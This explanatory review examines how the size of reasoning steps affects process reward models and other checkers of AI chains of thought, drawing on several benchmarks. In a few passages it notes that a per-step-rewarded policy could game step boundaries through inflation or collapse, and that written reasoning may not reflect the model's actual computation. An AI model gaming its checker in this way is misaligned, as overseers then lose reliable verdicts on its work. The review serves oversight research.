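# How the size of reasoning steps changes what process oversight can catch

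## What is a reasoning step, and who decides where it ends?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually write out their reasoning on a hard problem before answering. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and someone deciding whether to trust the answer can read it too. Process oversight means checking the intermediate steps of reasoning or action as well as the result.

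A person or a rule has to divide a chain of thought into steps before anyone can check them. A language model writes the chain as one long run of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, and nothing in that run settles where one thought stops and the next starts. Here, a step is a contiguous piece of reasoning that receives one verdict, and a step boundary is where one step ends and the next begins. Granularity is the size of the steps, from coarse (few large steps) to fine (many small ones). *TRACES* (2026), a paper on monitoring model reasoning, reviewed how researchers divide chains of thought and found no consensus on what a step is.

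A step is also only a piece of text. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) warn in *ABDUCTIONBENCH* against treating written reasoning as a direct record of the model's internal computation. A checker that approves every step has therefore assessed only the written argument.

### Checking the answer, checking the work

Outcome supervision trains or selects a model by its final result alone. In one current form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with the known correct one and gives a reward if they match. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's appeal as a reliable reward that needs no labels on steps.

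Checking only the final answer passes solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians check solutions by a dozen open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest, Olympiad-level set. Those models are old now, and the exact percentages will have changed.

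Process supervision means training or selecting a model based on judgments of its individual reasoning steps. In the best-known test, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. They used these labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step given the problem and the steps before it. Choosing among 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems, the PRM picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers did worse, however many attempts it had to choose from. Because the two models had been trained on different data, the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and the one trained on step labels again did better.

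Formally, let x be the problem and s₁, s₂, …, sₖ the steps. A PRM computes, for each t,

rₜ = f(x, s₁, …, sₜ),

usually a number between 0 and 1. The score for step t depends on everything up to and including that step, and on nothing after it. An outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole solution.

This definition assumes the text has already been divided into steps. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) instead define a PRM as taking in the undivided text and returning a list of pairs, each made of a piece of the text and its reward. The PRM therefore also divides the text, and an outcome reward model is a PRM that returns only one piece. Their definition suits this report better because two checkers with identical judgement will return different verdicts if they divide the text differently.

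PRMs are mainly used to choose among finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues did, or to reward a policy, the model whose reasoning is being checked or trained. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried both uses in *MATH-SHEPHERD*. In their training runs, a small model, Mistral-7B, started at 77.9% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Rewarding whole solutions raised its accuracy to 81.8%, while giving rewards at the end of every step raised it to 84.1%.

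### One solution, cut three ways

A rectangle has perimeter 30 and its length is twice its width. What is its area? Suppose a model writes this:

1. Width w and length 2w.
2. 2(w + 2w) = 30.
3. So 5w = 30.
4. w = 6.
5. Length 12.
6. Area 72.

Line 3 contains a mistake. Twice 3w is 6w, so the correct width is 5, the length is 10 and the area is 50. The following comparison shows what a competent checker can report at three step sizes.

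| Cut | Verdicts | What the checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| One block | Lines 1–6: wrong | There is a mistake somewhere in six lines |
| Three steps | Set-up (1–2): correct. Solve (3–4): wrong | The mistake is in line 3 or line 4 |
| Six lines | 1: correct. 2: correct. 3: wrong | The move from 2(w + 2w) to 5w is the mistake |

Judging the whole solution as one block resembles outcome supervision, and for this solution both give the same verdict. They would disagree if a second error cancelled the first and the area came out at the correct value of 50. The answer check would then pass the solution, but a checker who read the block would still fail it.

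The table stops at the first wrong step. It is unclear how a checker should judge line 4, because w = 6 follows correctly from 5w = 30 but is false. Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench avoids this question by asking only for error localisation, in which the checker returns the index of the earliest wrong step in a solution, or −1 if every step is sound.

Lightman and colleagues had also used first-error labelling, marking steps up to the first wrong one and then stopping. This takes about as much human effort as judging the whole solution, because without an answer key, labellers have to find the first mistake to show that a solution is wrong. The label also depends on how the solution is divided into steps, since the same mistake could be in step 1 of 1, step 2 of 3 or step 3 of 6.

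Human labelling is slow and expensive, so Wang and colleagues labelled steps automatically. A second model, the "completer", finishes the solution several times from the end of each step (eight times in their main set-up). Each of these completions is a rollout. The step's soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise.

In the rectangle problem, most completions from the end of line 2 should reach 50. From the end of line 3, a completion that builds on 5w = 30 reaches 72, and only one that goes back and repairs the slip reaches 50. If one in eight does so, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1, which marks the slip as a good step. Wang and colleagues trained on the hard labels, which suited a standard language-model pipeline. A rollout measures a step's chance of leading to the right answer, which is related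 to the step's correctness but not the same. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes combining rollouts with a language model that judges the steps directly.

### From step scores to one score

Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the step scores into one number. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three common rules, which use the minimum score, the average score or the last step's score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is correct. Summing the scores is common in reinforcement learning.

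The rule and the cut interact, as the rectangle example shows. A PRM that scores each piece only on whether it follows from what came before might give 0.9 to a sound piece and 0.1 to a piece containing the slip.

| Rule | One block | Three steps | Six lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Last step | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
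| Sum | 0.10 | 1.90 | 4.60 |

Averaging the step scores raises the same wrong solution from terrible to respectable as the steps get smaller, because the correct lines dilute the bad one. Using only the last step's score misses the error at both of the finer divisions. That rule makes more sense for scores learned from rollouts, where a low chance of success after line 3 should carry through to line 6. Multiplying the scores penalizes solutions with more steps, a bias that Lightman and colleagues acknowledge and call slight. A flawless solution scoring 0.9 per step gets 0.73 in three steps and 0.53 in six.

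In practice, the choice of rule often matters less than it does with these invented numbers. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared last-step and product scoring on four language models, and the averages differed by at most one point. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found larger effects. The maximum did badly, as one would expect, since a single good step can give a high score to a solution whose other steps are bad. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper adopts the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

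*Grounding the Score* (2026) prefers the geometric mean, after trying alternatives such as the share of steps judged correct and the position of the first error divided by the number of steps. Both alternatives divide by the step count, so whoever sets the step boundaries also affects the score. A small difference between scoring rules at one step size, such as the one Lightman and colleagues measured on solutions cut at line breaks, doesn't show how much the rules would differ at another.

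### Who draws the boundary

Most boundaries come from a rule that a developer wrote. According to *PDCR* (2026), the most common rule starts a new step at every line break or after the punctuation that ends a sentence. Many researchers prefer to split at blank lines. *ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026), for instance, defines a step as a contiguous span of tokens that ends with a blank line. *TRACES* argues that sentences tend to be too small for mathematics, because one step of a derivation often takes several. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ignores the content and groups tokens into steps of roughly fixed length.

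Other rules look for telltale words. A rule that cuts at "so" would split the rectangle solution once, just before the slip. *ATTNPO* (2026) has a more elaborate scheme with three families of phrase:

- "Wait" and its relatives signal doubt or a change of direction, and always open a new segment.
- "First" and similar words move the reasoning along. They count only after a blank line, and the segment they open then merges with the one after it, unless that one begins with an expression of doubt, in which case it merges backwards.
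- "Therefore" and other summing-up words also count only after a blank line, and their segment joins the one before.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) also cuts the response at discourse markers from a list, then runs rollouts from the boundaries and rewards each segment according to the change in the estimated chance of solving the problem. If the procedure accepts no cut, the whole response becomes one segment. A developer can also cut where the model's uncertainty about its next token is high.

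A second option is to have an independent labeller decide where each step ends. Zheng and colleagues did this for ProcessBench after finding that splitting solutions at blank lines gave very uneven steps. Some solutions broke into logically incomplete fragments, while others combined several moves in one long paragraph. They deleted every line break and had a separate model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, put blank lines back in sensible places. The model altered the solution itself in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. Salimi and colleagues likewise have a "segmentation judge" split each chain of thought before a reasoning judge scores it.

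The policy can also mark its own steps. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) instructs the model to wrap each step in numbered opening and closing tags. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) has the model write the headings "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and treats valid headings as the step boundaries. *TRACES* raises doubts about special markers because they add tokens and models make mistakes with a format absent from their pre-training.

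The policy can also set step boundaries without writing them into its answers. Sullivan and Koller studied GRPO, a popular training algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and rewards each by its outcome. They proved that, under mild assumptions, this amounts to using a hidden PRM. When several answers begin with the same tokens, the shared stretch acts as a step that ends where the answers diverge, and its reward is the average outcome of the answers that share it.

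These categories of authorship overlap because the policy can affect where a developer's rule makes cuts. A developer may write the rule "cut at every blank line", but the policy determines where the blank lines go, as it does with "wait" and "so". Of the developer's rules above, only the fixed token count keeps the policy from determining where the cuts fall, though the policy still determines how much text there is.

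Letting the model decide where steps end was harmless for Lightman and colleagues, because they trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line and then didn't train it further, so moving a line break could not earn it any reward. A policy that is rewarded per step can earn more by splitting its work needlessly (step inflation) or by packing it into one or two steps (step collapse).

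### When the cut falls in the wrong place

A rule the policy cannot influence may instead cut through the middle of a thought. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025; a different Zheng) observe in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that most PRMs divide steps using rigid cues such as line breaks, which often don't match the structure of the reasoning. A PRM can then penalise a valid partial step merely because the cut fell at an awkward point.

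In a correct version of the rectangle solution, line 3 reads "So 6w = 30". Many models handle numbers one digit at a time, so a fixed token count could end a step after "So 6w = 3" and leave the "0" for the next one. The checker would then be given a false equation, although the model made no mistake. Cutting line 2 at the equals sign would cause a milder problem, because the PRM would have to score "2(w + 2w)", which is not a statement that can be true or false.

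The survey uses computer code as its example, where steps are harder to separate because code is nested. A line that opens a loop means little until the loop closes. Judging every line adds noise and breaks up the syntax, but judging only whole functions loses much of the detail that made judging steps attractive. Mathematics has less of this problem, according to the survey, because a new line often marks a new step in the reasoning.

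This is only an argument, since the survey does not report how often poorly placed step boundaries lead to bad verdicts. But the uneven steps in ProcessBench show that the conditions for the problem are common, at least where solutions come from many different models.

Zheng and colleagues suggest addressing this with PRMs that judge at several scales at once, or with a critic that follows the model's internal states continuously instead of dividing the reasoning into steps. They also propose that models learn to mark the natural units of their own reasoning with special boundary tokens. This might well put the boundaries in better places, but it would also return the choice of where they go to the model being inspected.

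## How does step size change where an error is found?

When a checker rejects a step, it also marks where the error may be. How much this helps depends on how much text the reader still has to search and how often the checker flags the right step.

The first is simple division. Take a solution of 600 tokens with one mistake in it, and cut it into equal steps.

| Number of steps | Tokens left to search in the flagged step | Chance that a random guess names the right step |
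|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 33% |
| 12 | 50 | 8.3% |
| 60 | 10 | 1.7% |

With three steps, a reader who trusts the flag still has a long paragraph to go through. With sixty, about one equation remains.

The second quantity tends to move the other way. If any checker names one of the 60 small steps, we can convert its answer into one about the 12 larger steps by looking up which of them contains the small one. Every correct answer stays correct, and some near misses become correct because the named step and the faulty step lie inside the same larger one. We can't do the reverse, because naming a larger step doesn't identify which small step inside it is faulty. Finding the faulty larger step is therefore never harder than finding the faulty small one, as long as the larger steps are made of whole smaller ones.

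As an invented example, suppose a 600-token solution is split into equal steps, and a checker names the step containing the error 90% of the time with three steps, 70% with twelve and 40% with sixty. A reader searches the flagged step and, if the flag was wrong, reads the whole solution. On average, the reader reads 240 tokens with three steps, 215 with twelve and 364 with sixty, so twelve steps require the least reading. If accuracy fell slowly enough as the steps got smaller, sixty steps would require the least.

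### How false alarms add up

Sound solutions matter too, because more steps give a checker more chances to be wrong about them. Suppose it wrongly flags each correct step with probability a, independently of the others. It clears one correct step with probability 1 − a and clears all n of them with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The chance that it flags a sound solution somewhere is therefore

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

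With a false-alarm rate (a) of 2% per step, a checker would reject 9.6% of sound solutions with 5 steps, 33% of those with 20 and 64% of those with 50. To keep the share rejected at 10%, a would have to be 2.1% for 5 steps, 0.5% for 20 and 0.2% for 50.

False alarms can also stop the checker from finding the first error in a solution that contains one. If that error is at step k, the checker has to accept the k − 1 sound steps before it and then flag step k. If it flags a sound step with probability a and catches a real error with probability d, it succeeds with probability (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹ × d. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* builds its training objective on the same product, but uses the model's own probability for each step instead of a fixed a and d. If the error is halfway through the 600-token solution, a is 2% and d is 80%, the checker identifies the right step 78% of the time when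 the error is in step 2 of 3, 72% when it is in step 6 of 12, and 45% when it is in step 30 of 60.

These calculations assume that the false-alarm rate per step, *a*, stays fixed as steps get shorter, which is doubtful. A ten-token step contains less to misjudge than a 200-token one. If the rate fell in proportion to step length, the number of steps would hardly matter. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 9.5% for 50 steps at 0.2% each, against 9.6% for 5 steps at 2% each. False alarms accumulate only to the extent that the rate falls more slowly than step length. Splitting a step in the middle of an equation could even raise the rate.

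It is also doubtful that the checker's errors are independent. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, point out that a PRM's verdicts overlap, because the text it judges at each step includes all the text it judged at the step before. The policy also wrote each step in view of the earlier ones. A checker that misreads the problem at the start will probably misjudge several steps in a row. If its mistakes always occurred together, the false-alarm rate for a sound solution would stay at the per-step rate *a*, however many steps the solution had. If they only tend to cluster, the rate lies between *a* and the formula's result, so 64% is closer to an upper limit than a prediction.

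The overlap between verdicts also caused a practical problem for Jia and colleagues. They were training a PRM using only the correctness of final answers, and at first they scored each solution by the highest error probability among its steps. The model soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step and a trivial value at every earlier one. The last step's score is based on the entire solution, so getting that score right was enough to satisfy the training objective. The PRM had become an outcome reward model, which could recognise a bad solution but not locate the error. They fixed this by taking a weighted average over all the steps, with more weight on those the model rated most likely to be wrong.

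### Finding the first error in mathematics

ProcessBench is the usual test of error localisation. Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide the solutions into more even steps, then gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, adding a fourth and fifth if the three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed on an answer. The remaining 3,400 average between five and nine steps, with more steps on harder problems.

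Even the annotators found it hard to locate errors. In the hardest set, the first three annotators agreed straight away on 80% of the sound solutions but only 48% of the faulty ones, where they had to pick the same step rather than just agree that nothing was wrong.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2A₁A₂ / (A₁ + A₂), where A₁ is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker names exactly the faulty step and A₂ is the share of sound solutions it approves. A checker that approves everything therefore scores zero. A checker gets no credit for naming a step next to the faulty one, so it would probably score lower on the same solutions divided into smaller steps.

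In the original 2024 results, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when asked to critique the solutions, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The best PRM, which the team trained on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, scored 56.5. PRMs from other groups scored between 26.6 and 42.1, and they got much worse as the problems got harder. One fell from 70.8 on grade-school problems to 21.0 on the hardest set. Harder problems involve harder mathematics as well as longer solutions, so the decline can't be attributed to the number of steps alone.

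More recent work on PRMs has focused on avoiding the need for step labels. Using only final answers, Jia and colleagues reached averages of 37.6 and 40.2 with two base models. The model in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, which uses neither step labels nor answers, scored 58.3 on the easiest set and 39.8 on the hardest. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a model with large-scale step supervision, strongest overall in its comparison, and concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for this task. The first two papers used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and their scores were far below the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024. General reasoning models have improved a great deal since then, so the best of them would very probably score higher than 87.9 now.

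All these scores depend on one way of cutting the solutions into steps. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* tests the effect of changing the cuts by merging some steps, splitting others and inserting noise. It compares an ordinary PRM, which reads from the beginning, with one that also reads the steps in reverse order and blends the two scores. The paper reports that F1 fell by an average of 7.52% for the ordinary model and 5.24% for the two-way model, which it describes as significantly more stable.

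Those percentages are relative to low starting scores. The ordinary model's average fell 1.9 points, from 24.6 to about 22.8, and the two-way model's fell 1.6 points, from 30.2 to about 28.6. The difference between those drops is weak evidence that either model is more robust. Neither lost much on average, although the ordinary model fell by six points in one of its twelve settings. The test also pools merged and split steps. Merging should make the right step easier to identify and splitting should make it harder, so a small average drop could result from two larger effects that partly cancel.

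### Every token or every fifteenth

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compares step sizes more directly. The method trains a reward model to tell good reasoning from bad, using worked examples instead of step labels. One version scores every token ("dense") and another scores every fifteenth token ("interval").

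One test of whether reward models can locate errors used correct solutions to grade-school problems, with one error planted in each by swapping an operator or changing a number. The final answer was left unchanged. The sharpest fall in the reward counted as a hit if it came within seven tokens of the planted error. The test was repeated with reward models built on three different language models.

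| Base model | Dense: hits | Dense: hits by chance | Interval: hits | Interval: hits by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9% | 31.3% | 65.5% | 52.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 80.6% | 33.1% | 86.1% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.3% | 31.8% | 78.9% | 52.9% |

The coarser scores get more raw hits in every comparison, but with fifteen-token blocks and short solutions, chance alone accounts for more than half the hits. The dense scores are ahead by 10 to 17 points when measured as gain over chance.

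That comparison is a little unfair to the interval version, because a checker that starts from 56% can gain at most 44 points. A fairer measure is the share of the possible gain that each version achieves. The dense version achieves 34%, 71% and 56% for the three models, and the interval version achieves 28%, 68% and 55%. The dense version still does better, but for two of the three models the gap is so small that most of the original difference came from the difficulty of the question.

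Unlike the interval version, the dense version can also be tested on whether its sharpest fall comes within one token of the planted error. It did in 48%, 66% and 62% of cases, where chance would give about 12%. Planted slips in grade-school arithmetic are probably easier to find than a model's own mistakes, so the rates for those would likely be lower.

When Fanconi and colleagues used the rewards to train policies, a single score at the end of the solution gave the best result in seven of nine combinations of model and task, although a different step size was best for locating errors. Dense rewards were less stable, which the researchers attributed to the policy learning from every token the reward model misjudged. In the worst case, a policy reached 38.4% on grade-school problems with dense rewards, compared with 85.8% with the single score.

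### Long reasoning, cut into sections

Current reasoning models write far longer solutions than those in ProcessBench. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 chains of thought averaging 4,418 tokens. They decided that labelling every paragraph would be too much work, partly because many paragraphs were very short or added little. They instead split each chain at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one sub-task. A chain has 16 sections on average, or about 276 tokens per section.

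Human annotators judged each section and, when they found an error, also recorded the smaller step where it began. The main test uses only the section labels. The task is to find every faulty section, whereas in ProcessBench it is to find the first faulty step.

Larger steps did not make the task easy. GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 score of 40.8. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. F1 here combines these two measures, so it isn't comparable with the ProcessBench score. False alarms were again a problem, even with only 16 verdicts to give. These results are from early 2025, and the models are now well out of date.

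The best PRM scored 29.2. He et al. had it flag any section whose score fell more than one standard deviation below the average, since thresholds tuned on ProcessBench might not suit longer reasoning. A PRM can rank sections well and still do badly under a fixed rule like this, so they also checked whether the faulty sections had the lowest scores. The lowest-scored section was faulty 49% of the time. The five lowest-scored sections included 83% of the faulty sections that five picks could have covered, while random picks would have found at least 31%. Five sections come to about 1,400 tokens, so a reader could skip roughly two thirds of the chain and still see most of the errors.

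General models prompted as critics read the whole chain at once, and they scored markedly lower on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The PRMs judged each chain section by section, and their scores held steady as chains got longer, though at a lower level. Most models were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a bad choice of strategy, which may not belong to any single step.

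### Agents: which action, and whose?

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as search engines and command lines. Its work divides naturally into steps because it has to wait for each tool to reply. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats each message from the agent, including any tool call in it, as one step. It contains 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps in total. Two people labelled every step as helpful, neutral or harmful. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that leads nowhere, such as opening a valid link to a page that no longer exists. Once an agent makes a mistake, all the steps that depend on it count as harmful until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

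The best of the 20 models tested as checkers was a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before it answers. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, not far below the 89.1% on which the two human labellers agreed. But it correctly identified the first harmful step in only 65.8% of runs. A run with no harmful step counted as correct if the model flagged none.

Fan and colleagues suggest that an early mistake sets off a cascade of errors, and that it is easier to see that the later steps are wrong than to find the first mistake. The labelling rule widens the gap between labelling steps correctly and locating the first error. Suppose a run has ten steps, the first mistake comes at step 4, and every step after it also counts as harmful. A checker that marks only steps 5 to 10 as harmful labels nine of the ten steps correctly but still names the wrong first error.

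The gap between step-label and first-error scores also widens on harder tasks. Without extended reasoning, the same Gemini model scored 2.9 points lower on step labels and 16.8 points lower on the first error when it moved from fairly simple research questions to harder ones. Someone who looked only at the step labels would have missed most of the decline.

These results also give a rough check on the independence assumption. Runs in the customer-service tasks average about 14 steps, and the best model labelled 83.4% of steps correctly. If each label were right or wrong independently at that rate, the model would label all 14 steps correctly in about 8% of runs. It actually found the first error in 63.6%. Finding the first error is easier than labelling every step correctly, because labels after that error don't count, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The checkers are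 also biased towards approval, so they raise fewer false alarms than their overall error rate would suggest, and their mistakes may well cluster in the more confusing runs. The scores don't show how much each factor contributes.

When several agents work together, a coarser question is which agent caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, compiled Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 such systems, labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Some of their methods did worse than random guessing.

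An agent's turns are scattered through the log, so naming the agent is not quite the same as naming one long step, but the earlier argument still applies. Each step belongs to one agent, so a checker that gives consistent answers will name the right agent whenever it names the right step, and its agent accuracy can't be lower than its step accuracy. There are also usually far fewer agents than steps, so a guess is more likely to be right. Part of the gap between 53.5% agent accuracy and 14.2% step accuracy is therefore due to naming the agent being an easier task, rather than to the checker's insight.

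### Why the easier answer is less useful for repair

Knowing exactly where an error is may matter very little for choosing among finished answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared ten PRMs on picking the best of eight solutions, and they all averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% accuracy. Two of them tied at 60.4%, even though they had scored 31.5 and 56.5 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors.

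Step size affects how much sound work a repair discards. Suppose the mistake in the 600-token solution is at token 345, and the policy rewrites everything from the start of the faulty step. With three steps, it starts again at token 201 and discards 144 tokens of sound work that came before the mistake. With twelve steps it discards 44, and with sixty only 4. A verdict on a 200-token step also doesn't show where in the step the mistake is, so the policy may change correct work and leave the mistake in place.

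In a multi-agent system, a developer who knows which agent was responsible for an error knows whose instructions to look at, but not which message, and the agent may have sent dozens. If the agent went wrong only because a tool returned bad data or another agent asked it for the wrong thing, the developer has to find the step where the error occurred to learn that.

A wrong location can be worse than a vague one, since it can lead someone to try to fix work that was correct. But exact-match scores make fine steps look worse than they are in practice. If a 600-token solution is split into sixty equal steps, a checker that misses by one step is off by ten tokens, and anyone who reads on to the next line will find the mistake. If the same solution is split into three steps, a miss by one step means reading another 200 tokens. ProcessBench gives both checkers a zero for that solution. Counting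 how many tokens a reader reads before reaching the mistake would make scores comparable across step sizes.

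## Which errors are missed when each step is judged alone?

A checker can miss some errors completely, instead of detecting a problem but flagging the wrong step. A large step can contain a mistake and still reach the right result. The whole argument can also fail even when each small step in it looks sound.

### Mistakes inside a merged step

Language models often repeat themselves, so some steps in a solution add nothing to the ones before. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, suspected that this repetition makes poor training data for PRMs. Their method, CFPRM, merges neighbouring steps in groups of a fixed size, called the window, without checking for repetition. Each merged step gets the label of its last member. The PRM trains on the largest merged steps first, then on smaller ones, and finally on the original steps.

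Their example is a seven-step solution in which steps 4 and 7 are wrong and the other five are correct. The complete windows get these labels:

| Window | Merged steps and their labels | Error in step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–2: correct. 3–4: wrong. 5–6: correct | Kept |
| 3 | 1–3: correct. 4–6: correct | Lost |
| 4 | 1–4: wrong | Kept |

An isolated wrong step keeps its label only if it comes last in its window. If its position is random, it loses its label with probability (C − 1)/C in a window of C steps, which is 1/2 for two steps, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four.

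Hu and colleagues based the rule on the idea behind rollout labels, that a partial solution is good if it can still lead to the right answer. In their example, the model makes an error in step 4 but recovers by the end of step 6. The label "correct" fairly describes the state of the solution at that point, but not the reasoning in steps 4 to 6. A stricter rule that marked a merged step wrong if any of its original steps was wrong would preserve the error but also penalise the recovery.

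Merging still improved accuracy in tests by Hu and colleagues. They trained PRMs on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, using two 7-billion-parameter models and three training objectives. Each PRM then picked the best of 8, 16, 32 or 64 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets. With a window of two, average accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.8 points in eleven of them and by 3.4, an outlier, in the other.

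Merging with a window of four no longer helped one objective, Q-ranking, which trains the PRM to rank steps by merit instead of scoring each one separately. The results were no better than without merging on one problem set and worse on the other. Hu and colleagues think this objective relies on how neighbouring steps relate, which a large window obscures.

Labels that hide errors can still produce a better PRM, partly because CFPRM also keeps the single-step labels. The PRM still trains on step 4 marked as wrong, and once trained it scores single steps. Hidden errors may also have been rare in practice. Lightman and colleagues' labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so if Hu and colleagues used those labels unchanged, a wrong step would normally have had no correct step after it to hide it. Merging also adds training examples, and this alone could explain some of the improvement.

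The other part of the answer is that the experiment measured only answer selection, which depends little on finding individual errors. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared seven PRMs on both tasks and found a rank correlation of −0.05 between finding errors and picking the best of eight answers. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0 on errors and 74.3 on selection, while a Qwen PRM scored 65.5 and 73.4. Seven PRMs with such similar selection scores can't give a precise correlation. Still, a gain of a point or two in selection is poor evidence that CFPRM finds errors better or worse.

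### Errors that lie between steps

Cutting a solution into small steps prevents this kind of hiding, but some errors don't sit inside any one step:

- An omitted case. A proof shows that a claim holds for positive numbers, then for negative numbers, and concludes that it holds for all numbers. It never deals with zero.
- A circular argument. Step 2 derives A from B, and step 9 derives B from A. Both derivations are valid, but the proof has established neither claim.
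- A shifted meaning. "The average household earns 30,000" may be true of the median. "Multiply the average by the number of households to get total income" works only for the mean.
- An unstated assumption. From x² = 3x, a solution divides both sides by x and gets x = 3. Dividing assumes that x isn't zero, and so loses the answer x = 0.

A PRM also sees the earlier steps, so it could in principle catch all of these errors, but it would have to compare step 9 with step 2 or respond to something missing from the text. It can also be hard to decide which step to blame. The steps for positive and negative numbers are both correct, so the error has to be marked at the step that extends the result to "all numbers". In the circular argument, step 2 looks fine until one reads step 9, and two careful labellers could reasonably name different steps as the first error.

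*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a real example of an omitted case, from a problem proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In its proof, a model wrote a number as an integer plus a remainder. It handled the case where the integer is odd and the remainder is at least 2/3, but ignored the case where the integer is even and the remainder is below 1/3. Human annotators caught the gap, but a fairly strong open model used as the checker accepted the step. The same checker accepted a step that equated the coefficients of two polynomials that were equal at only one point.

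Song and colleagues built PRMBench to measure how well checkers handle different kinds of error. They took correct solutions to competition problems and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a chosen type of error, which gave 6,216 problems averaging 13.4 steps. The score combines how well a checker identifies faulty steps with how well it identifies correct ones, and random guessing scores 50. The results below are for people, one of the two top-scoring general models, and the best PRM.

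| What the checker must recognise | People | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 80.2 | 68.5 | 50.4 |
| Circular logic | 81.7 | 63.8 | 58.8 |
| A statement that contradicts known facts | 84.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| A contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| A rule used where it doesn't apply | 81.3 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| A false statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
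| A missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| A subtly altered statement that looks right | 82.1 | 65.7 | 71.2 |
| Several different solutions, all correct | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

Both models fall 21 points short of people on missing premises. The gap is about 14 points on contradictions between steps, not much more than the 11 or 12 on plain factual errors, so an error that spans two steps isn't necessarily hard to find. Missing premises are probably harder because the checker has to notice something that isn't in the text, while both halves of a contradiction are there to compare.

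The PRMs' low scores on circular logic don't tell us how often they would accept a proof that assumes its own conclusion. Song and colleagues count circular logic as a form of redundancy, in which the reasoning leaves a point and later returns to it. Every statement in such a loop may be true, so a PRM that has learned to score correctness will approve it, which is right by the standard it was trained on.

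Newer results on the same test are only a little better. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on about 12,000 paired examples. The model's score rose from 55.0 to 60.2 on circular logic and from 57.7 to 60.4 on missing premises, both well below its 73.3 on factual errors. General models have probably improved more. On *MedPRMBench* (2026), which applies the same scoring to medical reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 75.4 overall, just ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. That score isn't directly comparable to the 68.8 above because the questions are different, and stronger models have come out since.

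Omitted steps are a typical error for checkers to miss, even when their job is to look for them. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) used a language model to check whether each solution's reasoning fully justified its answer. The researchers reviewed 17 cases where GPT-5.4 disagreed with that checker and found the checker wrong in 13. In ten of those 13, it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. Such mistakes affected only a small fraction of the solutions.

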